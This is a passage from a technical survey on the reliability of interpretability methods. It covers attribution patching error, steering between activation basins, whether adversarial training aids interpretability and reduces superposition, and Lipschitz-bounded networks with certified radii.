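Patching every component of a large model separately takes many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the gradient at each component by the change that patching would make there. Like steering, it assumes that the output changes linearly with the activations. In the May 2026 post, these estimates captured only 23 to 47 per cent of the true effect across three model families.

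*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies this error in models from five families, with up to 9 billion parameters. If the patch changes an activation by δ, the largest part of the error is usually ½ δ·Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. The paper's warning score is the size of this term divided by the size of the estimate. When the third derivative is zero, requiring a score below τ is the same as the safe-push rule. In the worked example, a push of 1 gives a score of 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate.

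They also traced the curvature to how later layers respond to the patch, which places the failure in the processing link. Earlier corrections were based on the curvature of the component itself, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function. The curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with the component's own curvature (r = 0.04). A correction based on the neuron alone left errors of more than 750 per cent, which was worse than no correction.

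Adding the missing term reduces the error, and dividing the patch into several steps reduces it further. In the worked example, the true value is 2.5, the uncorrected estimate is 1 and the corrected estimate is 2. Using five smaller steps, each with its own correction, gives 2.48. On Llama 3.1 8B, five steps cut the error by up to 82 per cent.

Plateaus would help explain why attribution patching underestimates effects. A gradient measured on a flat stretch is close to zero, even if the patch carries the activation over a boundary. But results from π0.5, a model that controls robots, do not fit this account well. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the two kinds of patching in that model (r = 0.089). The underestimates grew towards the later layers, although plateaus are sharpest when many layers follow the patch. For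 changes to words about direction, attribution patching predicted a large positive effect when the real effect was negative.

Averaging over many prompts does not remove these errors, because a component's error tends to have the same sign from prompt to prompt (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*). In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error. Because the errors are partly predictable, Zhang and colleagues could measure exact effects on a few prompts and use them to correct the estimated average effects on other prompts. This cut the error by 75 to 79 per cent in a factual-recall task. On a single prompt, where they had to learn the correction from other components, the reduction was at most 26 per cent.

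### Steering between regions

If activations lie in separate basins, a steering vector should work by moving an activation from one basin to another. Finlayson and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Along the direction for refusing requests, they found one basin with activations from compliant answers and another with activations from refusals. When they asked the model why the sky is blue and moved only the activation at the first token of its answer into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer.

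In a larger test, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. They compared a fixed push with one adjusted for each activation so that it landed at the slowest point of the next basin. The table gives the share of the model's top predictions that were still not Chinese.

| Size of push | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, not tuned | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 11.2% | 8.2% |
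| Adjusted to the basin | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each activation | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Adjusting the push closed 37 per cent of the gap between the tuned push and the best possible one on other web text, but only 9 per cent on Wikipedia. Basins therefore help predict how far to push, but something else causes much of the variation between activations. The best direction to push may also vary. *Curveball Steering* (2026) divided a model's activations into clusters and computed a steering vector for each, and these vectors differed considerably from the single vector for the whole set.

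The distance an activation is moved is also a poor guide to the effect on the model, because the effect depends heavily on direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measured how sharply the loss for a target behaviour curves as a steering vector changes, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The curvature was 50 to 3,727 times as high in the most curved direction as in the least curved. Only 1 to 5 per cent of an ordinary steering vector's squared length lay in the 15 most curved directions. In a Llama model, removing a part that made up 2.6 per cent of the squared length reduced the vector's effect on the predicted words to between a quarter and a third of its original size.

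These highly curved directions were almost unrelated to the directions in which activations vary most. The average cosine similarity between the two sets was 0.077, about what random directions would give. This is a problem for SAEs because their training penalizes reconstruction error equally in all directions. A 2 per cent error may hardly affect the output in a flat direction but change it considerably in a curved one.

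The measurements support the processing link for most small moves that start from a real activation and stay inside its region. The link fails at the boundaries between regions, and it is weaker along the few directions to which the later layers are most sensitive, which include many candidate features. Tests with random noise will usually miss these failures. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction, so nearly all of the noise lies in other directions. Steering and patching often push along feature directions and across boundaries on purpose, so researchers who use them need to measure the response along the path they take.

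## Are networks trained to resist small perturbations easier to interpret?

If a network is hard to explain because it reacts sharply to tiny changes, one remedy is to train it not to. The standard method is adversarial training, which researchers designed as a defence against attacks. They soon noticed that the resulting image classifiers also seemed easier to understand.

### Training on the worst small change

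Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its average loss on the training inputs. Adversarial training instead lowers the average of

max loss(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all changes δ with |δ| ≤ ε,

where y is the right answer for the input x and ε limits the size of the change. No one can compute this maximum exactly for a deep network, so training repeats an approximate loop:

1. For each input in a batch, take several gradient steps that raise the loss, pulling the input back whenever the total change exceeds ε.
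2. Update the weights to lower the loss on the changed inputs, keeping the original answers.
3. Move to the next batch and search again, because the updated network has different weak points.

With a ten-step search, each update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one. The network learns to resist only the kind of change that the search covers, and it usually loses some accuracy on ordinary images.

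### Early evidence from image classifiers

Researchers often label a neuron by looking at the images that activate it most. Dong, Su and colleagues tested such labels on 500,000 adversarial images in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017). One neuron in VGG-16 responded to bird heads in ordinary photographs. Among the adversarial images, it responded to many kinds of object, most of which the network misclassified as birds, but not to altered pictures of real birds. The label "bird head" was therefore wrong, although "evidence for the class bird" would have fit these responses. Dong and colleagues proposed a form of adversarial training that also makes a network's activations for an altered image resemble those for the original.

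In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues found that adversarially trained classifiers had neurons that matched concepts people recognise. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) also describes the attribution maps of such classifiers as closer to human perception than those of ordinary networks.

Ilyas and colleagues suggested a reason in the same year. They altered images so that a network would mistake each one for some other class, then labelled the images with that wrong class. The labels looked wrong to a person, yet new networks trained on these images did surprisingly well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The alterations must have contained patterns that predict the class but that people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues called such patterns non-robust features because a small change to the image can reverse them.

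On this account, explanations made only of human concepts leave out some of the evidence an ordinary network uses. Suppose a classifier gets 60 per cent of its evidence for "cat" from ears and whiskers and the rest from a texture that people can't see. An accurate attribution map would look partly like noise, and a method that cleaned it up would make it less accurate. Adversarial training discourages the network from using the texture, so human concepts describe the resulting network better. But an explanation of this robust network doesn't apply to the ordinary one, which still uses the texture.

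Not every adversarial example exploits predictive patterns. In 2019, Nakkiran constructed changes that fooled one network but not others trained identically, and these changes contained almost no pattern that another network could learn from. Nakkiran had to add a term to the search objective to produce them, which suggests that ordinary attacks mostly do exploit predictive patterns.

### Clearer maps are not always truer

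The maps of robust networks look tidy partly because of the attack chosen for training. If an attack can change each pixel value by at most ε, then to a first approximation it can change a class score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Training against this attack therefore penalizes that sum. If the attack instead limits the Euclidean length of the change, training penalizes the Euclidean length of the gradient.

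The two penalties can favour different maps for the same data. Suppose the second of two pixels always has 0.9 times the value of the first. A network can then compute the same score with the gradient (1, 0) or (0.55, 0.50). The absolute slopes add up to 1 and 1.05 respectively, so training against the per-pixel attack favours the map that highlights only the first pixel. The Euclidean lengths are 1 and 0.74, so training against the other attack favours the map that highlights both. Each map is exact for its own network, but the sparser one gives no extra information about which pixel matters in the data.

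Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks. As the data and the number of neurons grow and the attacks shrink at suitable rates, training approaches a classifier that, among the most accurate ones possible, minimizes a combination of the average gradient penalty and a measure of complexity. The proof uses an objective that exactly matches adversarial training only for certain loss functions. *Robust Explainability* reports that networks trained against the two kinds of attack do have different maps.

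Tests of whether the maps are faithful give mixed results. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) found that the maps of robust networks did better on the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest-scoring point lies on the object. The Pointing Game measures agreement with people, so a network that used the background would score badly even if its map were perfect. Robust networks also did better on Deletion, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first and gives a better score the faster the network's confidence falls, but worse on Insertion, which adds those pixels first and gives a better score the faster confidence rises.

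Both scores correlate strongly with the network's confidence. If one network is always half as confident as another, the same map gets half the Deletion score, which counts as better, and half the Insertion score, which counts as worse. Adversarial training usually lowers confidence, so it could produce this pattern without making any map more or less faithful.

Student judges in a study by Bhusal and colleagues preferred maps from adversarially trained networks with blurred activations. The researchers report only that the blurring did not reduce faithfulness, so the preference is evidence of readability alone. That benefit may disappear outside images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that robust patterns in other kinds of data need not match anything people perceive, and that adversarial training can then reduce the fidelity of explanations.

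### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis propose another reason why robust networks are easier to interpret. They argue that adversarial training reduces the overlap between features, so each neuron responds to fewer unrelated things.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features compressed into 20 hidden units. They varied how often each feature was present, from every input down to one in ten. As in the original experiments, rarer features led to more superposition, which they measured as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units. This approximates the number of features per dimension, because a learned feature direction has a length of about 1. They then attacked each network with changes a tenth as long as the average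 input.

Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dipped when the networks stored features in antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but the interference formula suggests a reason. In such a pair, the reading of the first feature is a₁ − a₂ and no other feature affects it, so an attacker cannot combine small contributions from many features.

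Gorton and Lewis then trained networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. When features were equally rare, these networks were less vulnerable than ordinary ones and had fewer features per dimension. In one pair they compared closely, average interference was twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. However, robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their level of superposition. The researchers suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as the total.

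Gorton and Lewis had no direct measure of superposition in real image classifiers, so they used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. They compared ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, one in the ordinary way and three to resist attacks of increasing size. SAEs with 8, 16 or 32 active entries reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. In a separate test, a strong attack raised the average number of active entries in the last stage from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis interpret this increase as interference, but an SAE may also use more entries because the attacked activations differ from those it was trained on.

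The paper contains an error about these networks. It calls them ResNet-18s but gives the widths of their four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-18 has widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512. A revision in September 2025 corrected a plotting mistake elsewhere but kept the ResNet-50 widths. The dictionaries had eight entries per dimension, so if the networks were ResNet-18s, the dictionaries were a quarter as large as the paper implies. The comparison should still hold if all four networks had the same design.

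### What a lower SAE error can mean

Gorton and Lewis say they know of no change other than reduced superposition that would lower the SAE's error. But the error would also fall if the network represented fewer features on each input. For example, two layers could each have 64 dimensions and 64 features at right angles, so that neither has any superposition, with 16 features active on each input in the first layer and 8 in the second. An SAE with one entry per feature that can use 8 entries at a time reconstructs the second layer perfectly but misses half the active features in the first. Shi and colleagues note that such alternative explanations of the SAE result remain untested.

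Some evidence suggests that robust networks represent fewer features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same toy set-up but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while an ordinary network kept all 100 at two of those levels. Representing fewer features also reduces overlap, so the two explanations go together here.

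Elimadi identifies the weak features with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, but the two match only loosely. The non-robust features in images are useful for predicting the class, whereas the weak features were just small. The attack was a tenth as long as the average input, or about 1 when one feature in ten is active. That is five times the largest value a weak feature can have, so the attack could easily overwhelm any of them.

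Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. They calculate each SAE entry's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, and define the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four entries with equal shares give F = 4, but if one entry has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

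In small networks that distinguished two classes of image, adversarial training as much as doubled F. With ten classes, F fell by up to 60 per cent. Wider networks were more likely to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on the small CIFAR-10 images, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds features that help resist attacks if the network has spare capacity, and removes features if it doesn't.

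This could be consistent with the ResNet-18 result of Gorton and Lewis, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave the network less spare capacity. But F measures how widely activity is spread across an SAE's entries, not the angles between the network's own features, and attacked inputs can raise F by activating more entries. Neither F nor the SAE's error is enough on its own to show that overlap has changed. Still, the increases are evidence against a general rule that robust networks are easier to read because they contain fewer features.

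### Narrow, deep networks

The superposition account also seems to predict that a deep, narrow network will be less robust than a shallow, wide one with the same number of weights and the same accuracy, because narrow layers would force features to overlap and the overlap would make the network vulnerable. In 2022, Huang and others (not the group that studied paraphrases and SAEs) found the opposite.

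The prediction assumes that every layer must hold the same features. Four layers of 512 units and sixteen layers of 256 units both have about a million weights between units, but the deeper network has 4,096 units rather than 2,048. If it can spread its features over more layers, they may overlap no more than they do in the wide network. The 2022 result is therefore evidence against a simple link between layer width and vulnerability, but weaker evidence against superposition as a cause. Stevinson and colleagues also found evidence against a simple link, since widening the last layer of their image classifiers barely improved accuracy under attack.

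### Evidence from a language model

Most of this work concerns images, but Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested a small language model, GPT-2 Small. Elimadi trained one copy of it normally and others on a mix of clean and attacked text, using the same billion tokens for each. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the attacks moved the vectors that represent the tokens by up to a tenth of their average length. In the most robust copy, an attack raised the prediction error by 0.36, compared with 1.64 in the normal one.

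Both copies still completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name more than 99 per cent of the time. An SAE reconstructed the robust copy's activations with 2.65 per cent less error than the normal copy's. At the words that matter for the task, 1,196 SAE entries were active for the robust copy, compared with 1,612 for the normal copy.

Elimadi then looked for the circuit behind this behaviour among the model's 32,491 internal connections. The table shows how many connections a circuit needed to recover a given share of the model's preference for the right name when all the others were patched from a prompt with the names swapped.

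| Share recovered | Normal copy | Robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Although the robust copy had a simpler SAE description, its circuit was no smaller at 70 or 85 per cent. It was much smaller at 90 and 95 per cent, and the same was true of three other robust copies and of a pair trained on different text. The counts come from a coarse grid, so the two models may differ slightly at 85 per cent.

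Even the large differences may not mean that the robust copy uses a smaller mechanism. Elimadi ranked the connections with a gradient-based form of attribution patching, which is less accurate the more curved the model's response is. If adversarial training straightens that response, the method will rank the robust copy's connections more accurately and find a smaller circuit, even if both copies use mechanisms of the same size. Ranking the connections by exact patching in both copies would test this.

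The robust copy did worse on a second task, which was to complete a date range with an end year later than the start year. The score, the probability of a valid year minus that of an invalid one, was 0.67 for the normal copy and 0.44 for the robust one. The robust copy used fewer SAE entries on this task too, but that may only reflect its weaker performance.

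## Does bounding a network's sensitivity make its explanations reliable?

Adversarial training protects a network only against the kinds of input change that its search covers. Building the network with bounded sensitivity instead ensures that no small change of any kind can move its scores far. This guarantee holds for every input, but it covers only the scores, and an explanation usually depends on more than those.

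### Building a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1

The largest singular value of a weight matrix W is the greatest factor by which multiplying by W stretches any vector. It is also the Lipschitz constant of the layer Wx + b, because b cancels when we subtract one output from another. ReLU never moves two numbers farther apart, so its constant is 1.

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. If one layer can at most double a distance and the next can at most triple it, the two together can stretch it at most sixfold. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to keep every layer's constant at 1 or below so that the whole network's constant is at most 1. Standard attention layers have no finite constant, so they don't fit this method.

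Spectral normalization keeps a layer within the limit by dividing W by its largest singular value. Delattre and Cao explain that training can estimate this value with little compute by repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and its transpose. But the division also shrinks every other direction. If a matrix stretches one direction by a factor of 4 and leaves another unchanged, the normalized matrix preserves the first and shrinks the second to a quarter. After five such layers, the second direction is down to about a thousandth of its original size. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because all their singular values are 1. According to *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025), they also generally make the product of the layer constants a tighter bound.

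Multiplying the layers' constants usually gives a bound far above an ordinary network's true sensitivity. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they change nothing and their true constant is 1. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) compared the bound with the greatest sensitivity that a search could find near each test image. The measured sensitivity was close to 0 per cent of the bound in ordinary networks and 6 to 35 per cent in networks trained to keep the bound low.

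### From a bound to a certified radius

Let F(x) be the list of class scores for an input x, with Lipschitz constant L, and let the margin M be the top score's lead over the runner-up. If the input changes by δ, the scores change by some vector s with |s| ≤ L|δ|. The top class's lead over a rival j changes by s_top − s_j. For a given length of s, this is largest when the two entries are equal in size and opposite in sign, which gives √2|s|. The label therefore cannot change as long as √2 L|δ| < M, so the certified radius is

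M / (√2 L).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) is an early source for this formula. With M = 1 and L = 1, the radius is about 0.71. Multiplying all the scores by 10 would raise both M and L tenfold and leave the radius unchanged, so we can't judge the radius from the margin M without also knowing L.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.71 could alter one value by 71 per cent of its range. The same change spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image alters each by about 3 grey levels out of 255, and over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, by about half a grey level.

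Brau and colleagues stress that such a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network confidently misclassifies an image, it gives the same wrong label throughout the certified neighbourhood. The certificate also covers only the label, so the network may compute that label in different ways at different points.

### Attributions that remove parts of the input

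The bound helps most with attribution methods that compare the network's outputs on complete and incomplete inputs. Leave-one-out replaces one input number with a baseline, such as zero, and records how much the output f falls. Shapley values, which the tool SHAP estimates, average this effect over every combination of the other numbers. RISE averages the output over random incomplete inputs that include the number being scored.

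A leave-one-out score is the difference between the network's outputs with and without one input number. If the input moves a distance r, each output changes by at most Lr, so the score changes by at most 2Lr. An input with d numbers has d scores, so the whole map moves by at most 2√d Lr. Khan and colleagues, who introduced astuteness to measure how often nearby inputs receive similar explanations, prove the same limit for Shapley values and half of it for RISE. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) generalize this work to other ways of removing input numbers and obtain the same limits for a fixed baseline. For CIFAR-10, 2√d is about 111, so the guarantee is weak. Leave-one-out can nearly reach its limit, because the same small change to the input can raise the output for the original image and lower it for every incomplete one.

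The function max(x₁, x₂) has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and shows how differently the methods behave. The baseline here is (0, 0).

| Method | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Leave-one-out | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) |
| Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

The inputs are 0.014 apart. Both gradient methods move all the credit from one number to the other, while the leave-one-out and Shapley maps change by only 0.014. However, leave-one-out gives almost no credit to either number, because each can stand in for the other. Shapley values divide the credit almost equally, even though only the larger number sets the output.

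How a method fills in the missing numbers also affects the constant. Lin and colleagues consider replacing them with values that are likely given the rest of the input, which keeps the incomplete inputs realistic. But the likely values can change quickly as the rest of the input changes. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the constant for an incomplete input rises from L to L + 2C, where C limits how fast the distribution of likely values changes. For two normally distributed inputs with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, their formula gives a C of about 5, so a network with L = 1 has a constant of about 11.

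Few ordinary networks have a useful bound that holds everywhere. Khan and colleagues therefore assume only that it holds for a share 1 − α of nearby pairs drawn from the data, and conclude that most of these pairs receive similar explanations. But removal methods run the network on incomplete inputs that may never occur in the data. The theorem for Shapley values accounts for this by replacing α with β, which may be larger. The theorem for leave-one-out keeps α, which appears to be a mistake. A network could give the same output for all real inputs, so that α = 0, and still change steeply when one input value is set to zero. Its leave-one-out scores would then differ sharply between neighbours. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 avoids this problem because its bound also covers incomplete inputs.

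Khan and colleagues trained the same four-layer network with strict, loose or no limits on its layers' Lipschitz constants. With stricter limits, explanations from SHAP, RISE and a leave-one-out method met the similarity requirement at lower values of λ, the largest allowed ratio between the change in the explanation and the change in the input. Part of this improvement may come from smaller outputs. Dividing a network's output by ten also divides every attribution by ten, so more pairs pass at any fixed λ even though the maps look the same. In a separate test, measured astuteness, the share of nearby pairs that meet the requirement, always exceeded the predicted minimum. However, that test counted two points as nearby if they were closer than the median distance between training points, which includes half of all pairs.

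Limiting a network's sensitivity cannot stabilize an explanation tool that is itself discontinuous. Khan and colleagues give the example of LIME for tabular data, which by default sorts each input number into a bin before fitting a simple model. Two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin's edge can receive completely different explanations, however smooth the network is. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) accounts for the tool by multiplying the network's constant by a second constant for the explanation, and proves that no smaller bound holds in general. However, the second constant limits how fast the explanation changes as the output changes, and no such constant exists for the gradient of max(x₁, x₂), since the two inputs in the table have equal outputs but different gradients.

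### Do the maps improve in practice?

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, compared maps from retrained networks instead of maps for neighbouring inputs. They split CIFAR-10 into five parts and trained five networks, each on a different four of the parts. For each image, they compared the map from the network that had not trained on it with the maps from the other four. They measured the distance between two maps as one minus the absolute value of their rank correlation.

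These distances give two scores. Generalizability is 1/(1 + the average distance) for images that both networks classify correctly, so it is high when the networks' explanations for the same correct answer are similar. Consistency measures whether maps differ more when one of the two networks is wrong, using the distance threshold that best separates the two cases. It is the share of pairs below the threshold for which both networks were right, plus the share of pairs above it for which one was wrong, minus 1. A score of 1 means perfect separation.

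| Method | Consistency, ResNet-18 | Consistency, 1-Lipschitz networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

Generalizability also rose for every method except Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, for which it fell. Grad-CAM gained the least, although it had less room to improve. These are the only two methods that use activations from inside the network. The Lipschitz bound alone cannot explain the gains, because two networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can have opposite gradients at the same image. All the networks were about 78 per cent accurate, which is low for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so a fully trained one might have done better.

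Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, combined the bound with a training loss from optimal transport. An optimal transport plan pairs the images of two classes so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. For classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the loss is

average f(x) for class −1 − average f(x) for class +1 + λ × average max(0, m − y f(x)).

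The first two terms push the scores of the two classes apart, and the Lipschitz limit stops them from growing without end. The last term, weighted by a constant λ, penalizes scores on the wrong side of zero or within m of it.

For the function that minimizes this loss, Serrurier and colleagues prove that the gradient at an image points along the line to its partner in the other class. If there is a gap between the classes and m is less than twice its width, the nearest point of the decision boundary is also on this line, at a distance exactly equal to the absolute value of the image's score, |f(x)|. The gradient map then shows how to turn the image into a member of the other class, so an adversarial example is a meaningful change to the image. In one demonstration, following the gradient turned a handwritten 0 into a 5. However, a trained network only approximates the ideal function.

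The experiments measured the fidelity and agreement of gradient maps on four image datasets. Fidelity is the correlation between the total importance of a group of pixels and the fall in the network's score when random noise replaces those pixels. Agreement is the rank correlation between the maps of nearby images.

| Dataset | Fidelity, 1-Lipschitz | Fidelity, ordinary | Agreement, 1-Lipschitz | Agreement, ordinary |
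|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| CelebA (moustache) | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The constrained networks did better on every dataset, but an agreement of 0.40 still leaves large differences between the maps of neighbouring images. The improvement doesn't extend to every method, since the fidelity of Grad-CAM on ImageNet fell from 0.046 to 0.029. The constrained and ordinary networks also differed in loss, activation functions and normalization, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the Lipschitz limit. On ImageNet, the constrained network was 67 per cent accurate and the ordinary one 75 per cent.

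Serrurier and colleagues also conclude that their networks do not need averaging over noise because gradient and SmoothGrad maps are almost identical, but their ImageNet results do not support this. The distance between the two maps was only 14 per cent smaller than in the ordinary network, and the fidelity of SmoothGrad was 0.001, compared with 0.240 for the plain gradient.

In another test, the constrained network's maps matched the image regions that people had marked as important better than maps from more than 100 other networks did. This shows that the maps are readable, but not that they are faithful. Even readable maps may not help users much. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports that attribution maps were enough to reveal biases in simple cases but did little to help people understand models in complex ones.

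### Why gradient maps can still jump

A Lipschitz constant of L limits the gradient's length to L, but not how suddenly the gradient can change. For example, the gradient of the max function jumps when a different input becomes the largest. According to Lin and colleagues, removal-based methods need a Lipschitz network, while gradient methods need a smooth gradient.

A better certificate doesn't stop explanations from changing abruptly. Suppose a class occupies a strip of input space 2 units wide. The best possible certified radius at each point is the distance to the nearer edge, which rises to 1 at the middle of the strip and then falls. Its gradient reverses at the middle because the nearest edge switches from one side to the other. The absolute value of Serrurier and colleagues' ideal function equals this distance, so the function's gradient must jump wherever an image has two nearest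 points on the boundary. The gradient maps on either side of the jump would both be correct, since each shows the shortest way out of the class.

Bounding the network's sensitivity does make SmoothGrad more stable. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove that if the norm of f's gradient never exceeds L, the SmoothGrad map is a Lipschitz function of the input, with a constant proportional to L/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. They give the constant as L/(2σ), but this is too small when f(x) = |x|; the correct value is about 0.8L/σ. With L = 1 and σ = 0.2, moving the input by 0.01 changes the map by at most 0.04. The same bound holds for a version of LIME that fits a linear model to the outputs around an input, because on average it gives the same map. Both results assume enough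 samples for the average to converge.

According to Lin and colleagues, weight decay limits a network's sensitivity and the curvature that makes its gradients change. In their experiments, weight decay made Shapley values more stable on wine-quality data and handwritten digits.

### A bound on the whole network does not cover its parts

Suppose the first half of a network divides its input by 1,000 and the second half multiplies by 1,000. The output equals the input, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and all its certificates are valid. But two activations in the middle that are 0.001 apart produce outputs that are 1 apart. The processing link therefore fails, and no test of inputs and outputs could reveal the failure.

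In any ReLU network, we can divide one layer's weights and biases by 1,000 and multiply the next layer's weights by 1,000 without changing any output, because ReLU preserves positive scale factors. The product of the layer constants also stays the same. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which concerns networks that compress and transmit data, uses a training penalty that depends only on this product, so individual layers can still have very large or very small constants. Weight decay discourages extreme imbalances because it penalizes each layer's weights directly.

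Measuring distances relative to the typical size of an activation removes the problem when the network shrinks every coordinate equally, but not when it shrinks only some. Suppose the first half of a network leaves one coordinate unchanged and divides the other by 1,000, and the second half multiplies that other coordinate by 1,000. The input (1, 1) then has the activation (1, 0.001) and the output (1, 1). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that dropped the second coordinate would lose only about a millionth of the activation's squared length, but putting its reconstruction back into the network would change the output to (1, 0). A claim about activations therefore needs a bound on the layers before or after them, and a stated scale for measuring distance in each direction.

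*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) shows how to combine such bounds. Its classifier turns an image into an activation and assigns it to the class of the nearest prototype, a stored example that also serves as the explanation. If the label is stable within a distance ε of the activation, and the layers before it have a Lipschitz constant of L near the image, then the label is stable within ε/L of the image. With ε = 1 and L = 2, the radius is 0.5. Without L, ε gives no radius around the image. Training limits L by penalizing violations at randomly sampled points, so the radius is an estimate rather than a guarantee. On handwritten digits, the network kept about 53 per cent accuracy under an attack that reduced the accuracy of unconstrained networks almost to zero.

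The table shows which of the three links each kind of bound secures.

| What has a known bound | Link secured | Explanations that benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the layers before the activation | Encoding | Probe readings, comparisons with prototypes |
| Sensitivity of the layers after the activation | Processing | Patching, steering, SAE reconstructions |
| Sensitivity of the whole network only | None of the three | Removal-based attributions, SmoothGrad |
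| Change in the gradient at the activation | Explanation, for gradient scores | Attribution patching |
| Sensitivity of the tool itself | Explanation | Probes, ReLU SAEs |

When every layer has a constant of at most 1, the first two rows apply. The reading of a probe with a direction of length 1 then changes no more than the input does. The certified radius also applies to changes inside the network. If the margin is 1, a steering vector or an SAE's reconstruction error must be at least 0.71 long to change the label. A much smaller change can still make a top-k SAE replace one concept with another, because the SAE's own cut-off causes the jump.

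## What does a sensitivity bound cost, and can language models have one?

Dividing all of a network's scores by a large enough number is enough to meet a Lipschitz bound, and it doesn't change any prediction or certified radius. Getting a useful radius is harder, because the network must give the right class a large lead with scores that can change only slowly as the input changes.

### Certified accuracy on images

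Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which no change up to a stated length, called the radius, can alter the prediction. The usual radius for Lipschitz-bounded networks is 36/255, or about 0.14, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by 0.65 of a grey level. Spread over a 224 by 224 image, it alters each value by less than a tenth of a level.

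*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) improved on all earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks at this radius. It uses orthogonal weight matrices and mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting channels sideways. The paper proves that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift.

| Dataset and training | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
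|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original images | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, trained for a small radius | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, trained for a large radius | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

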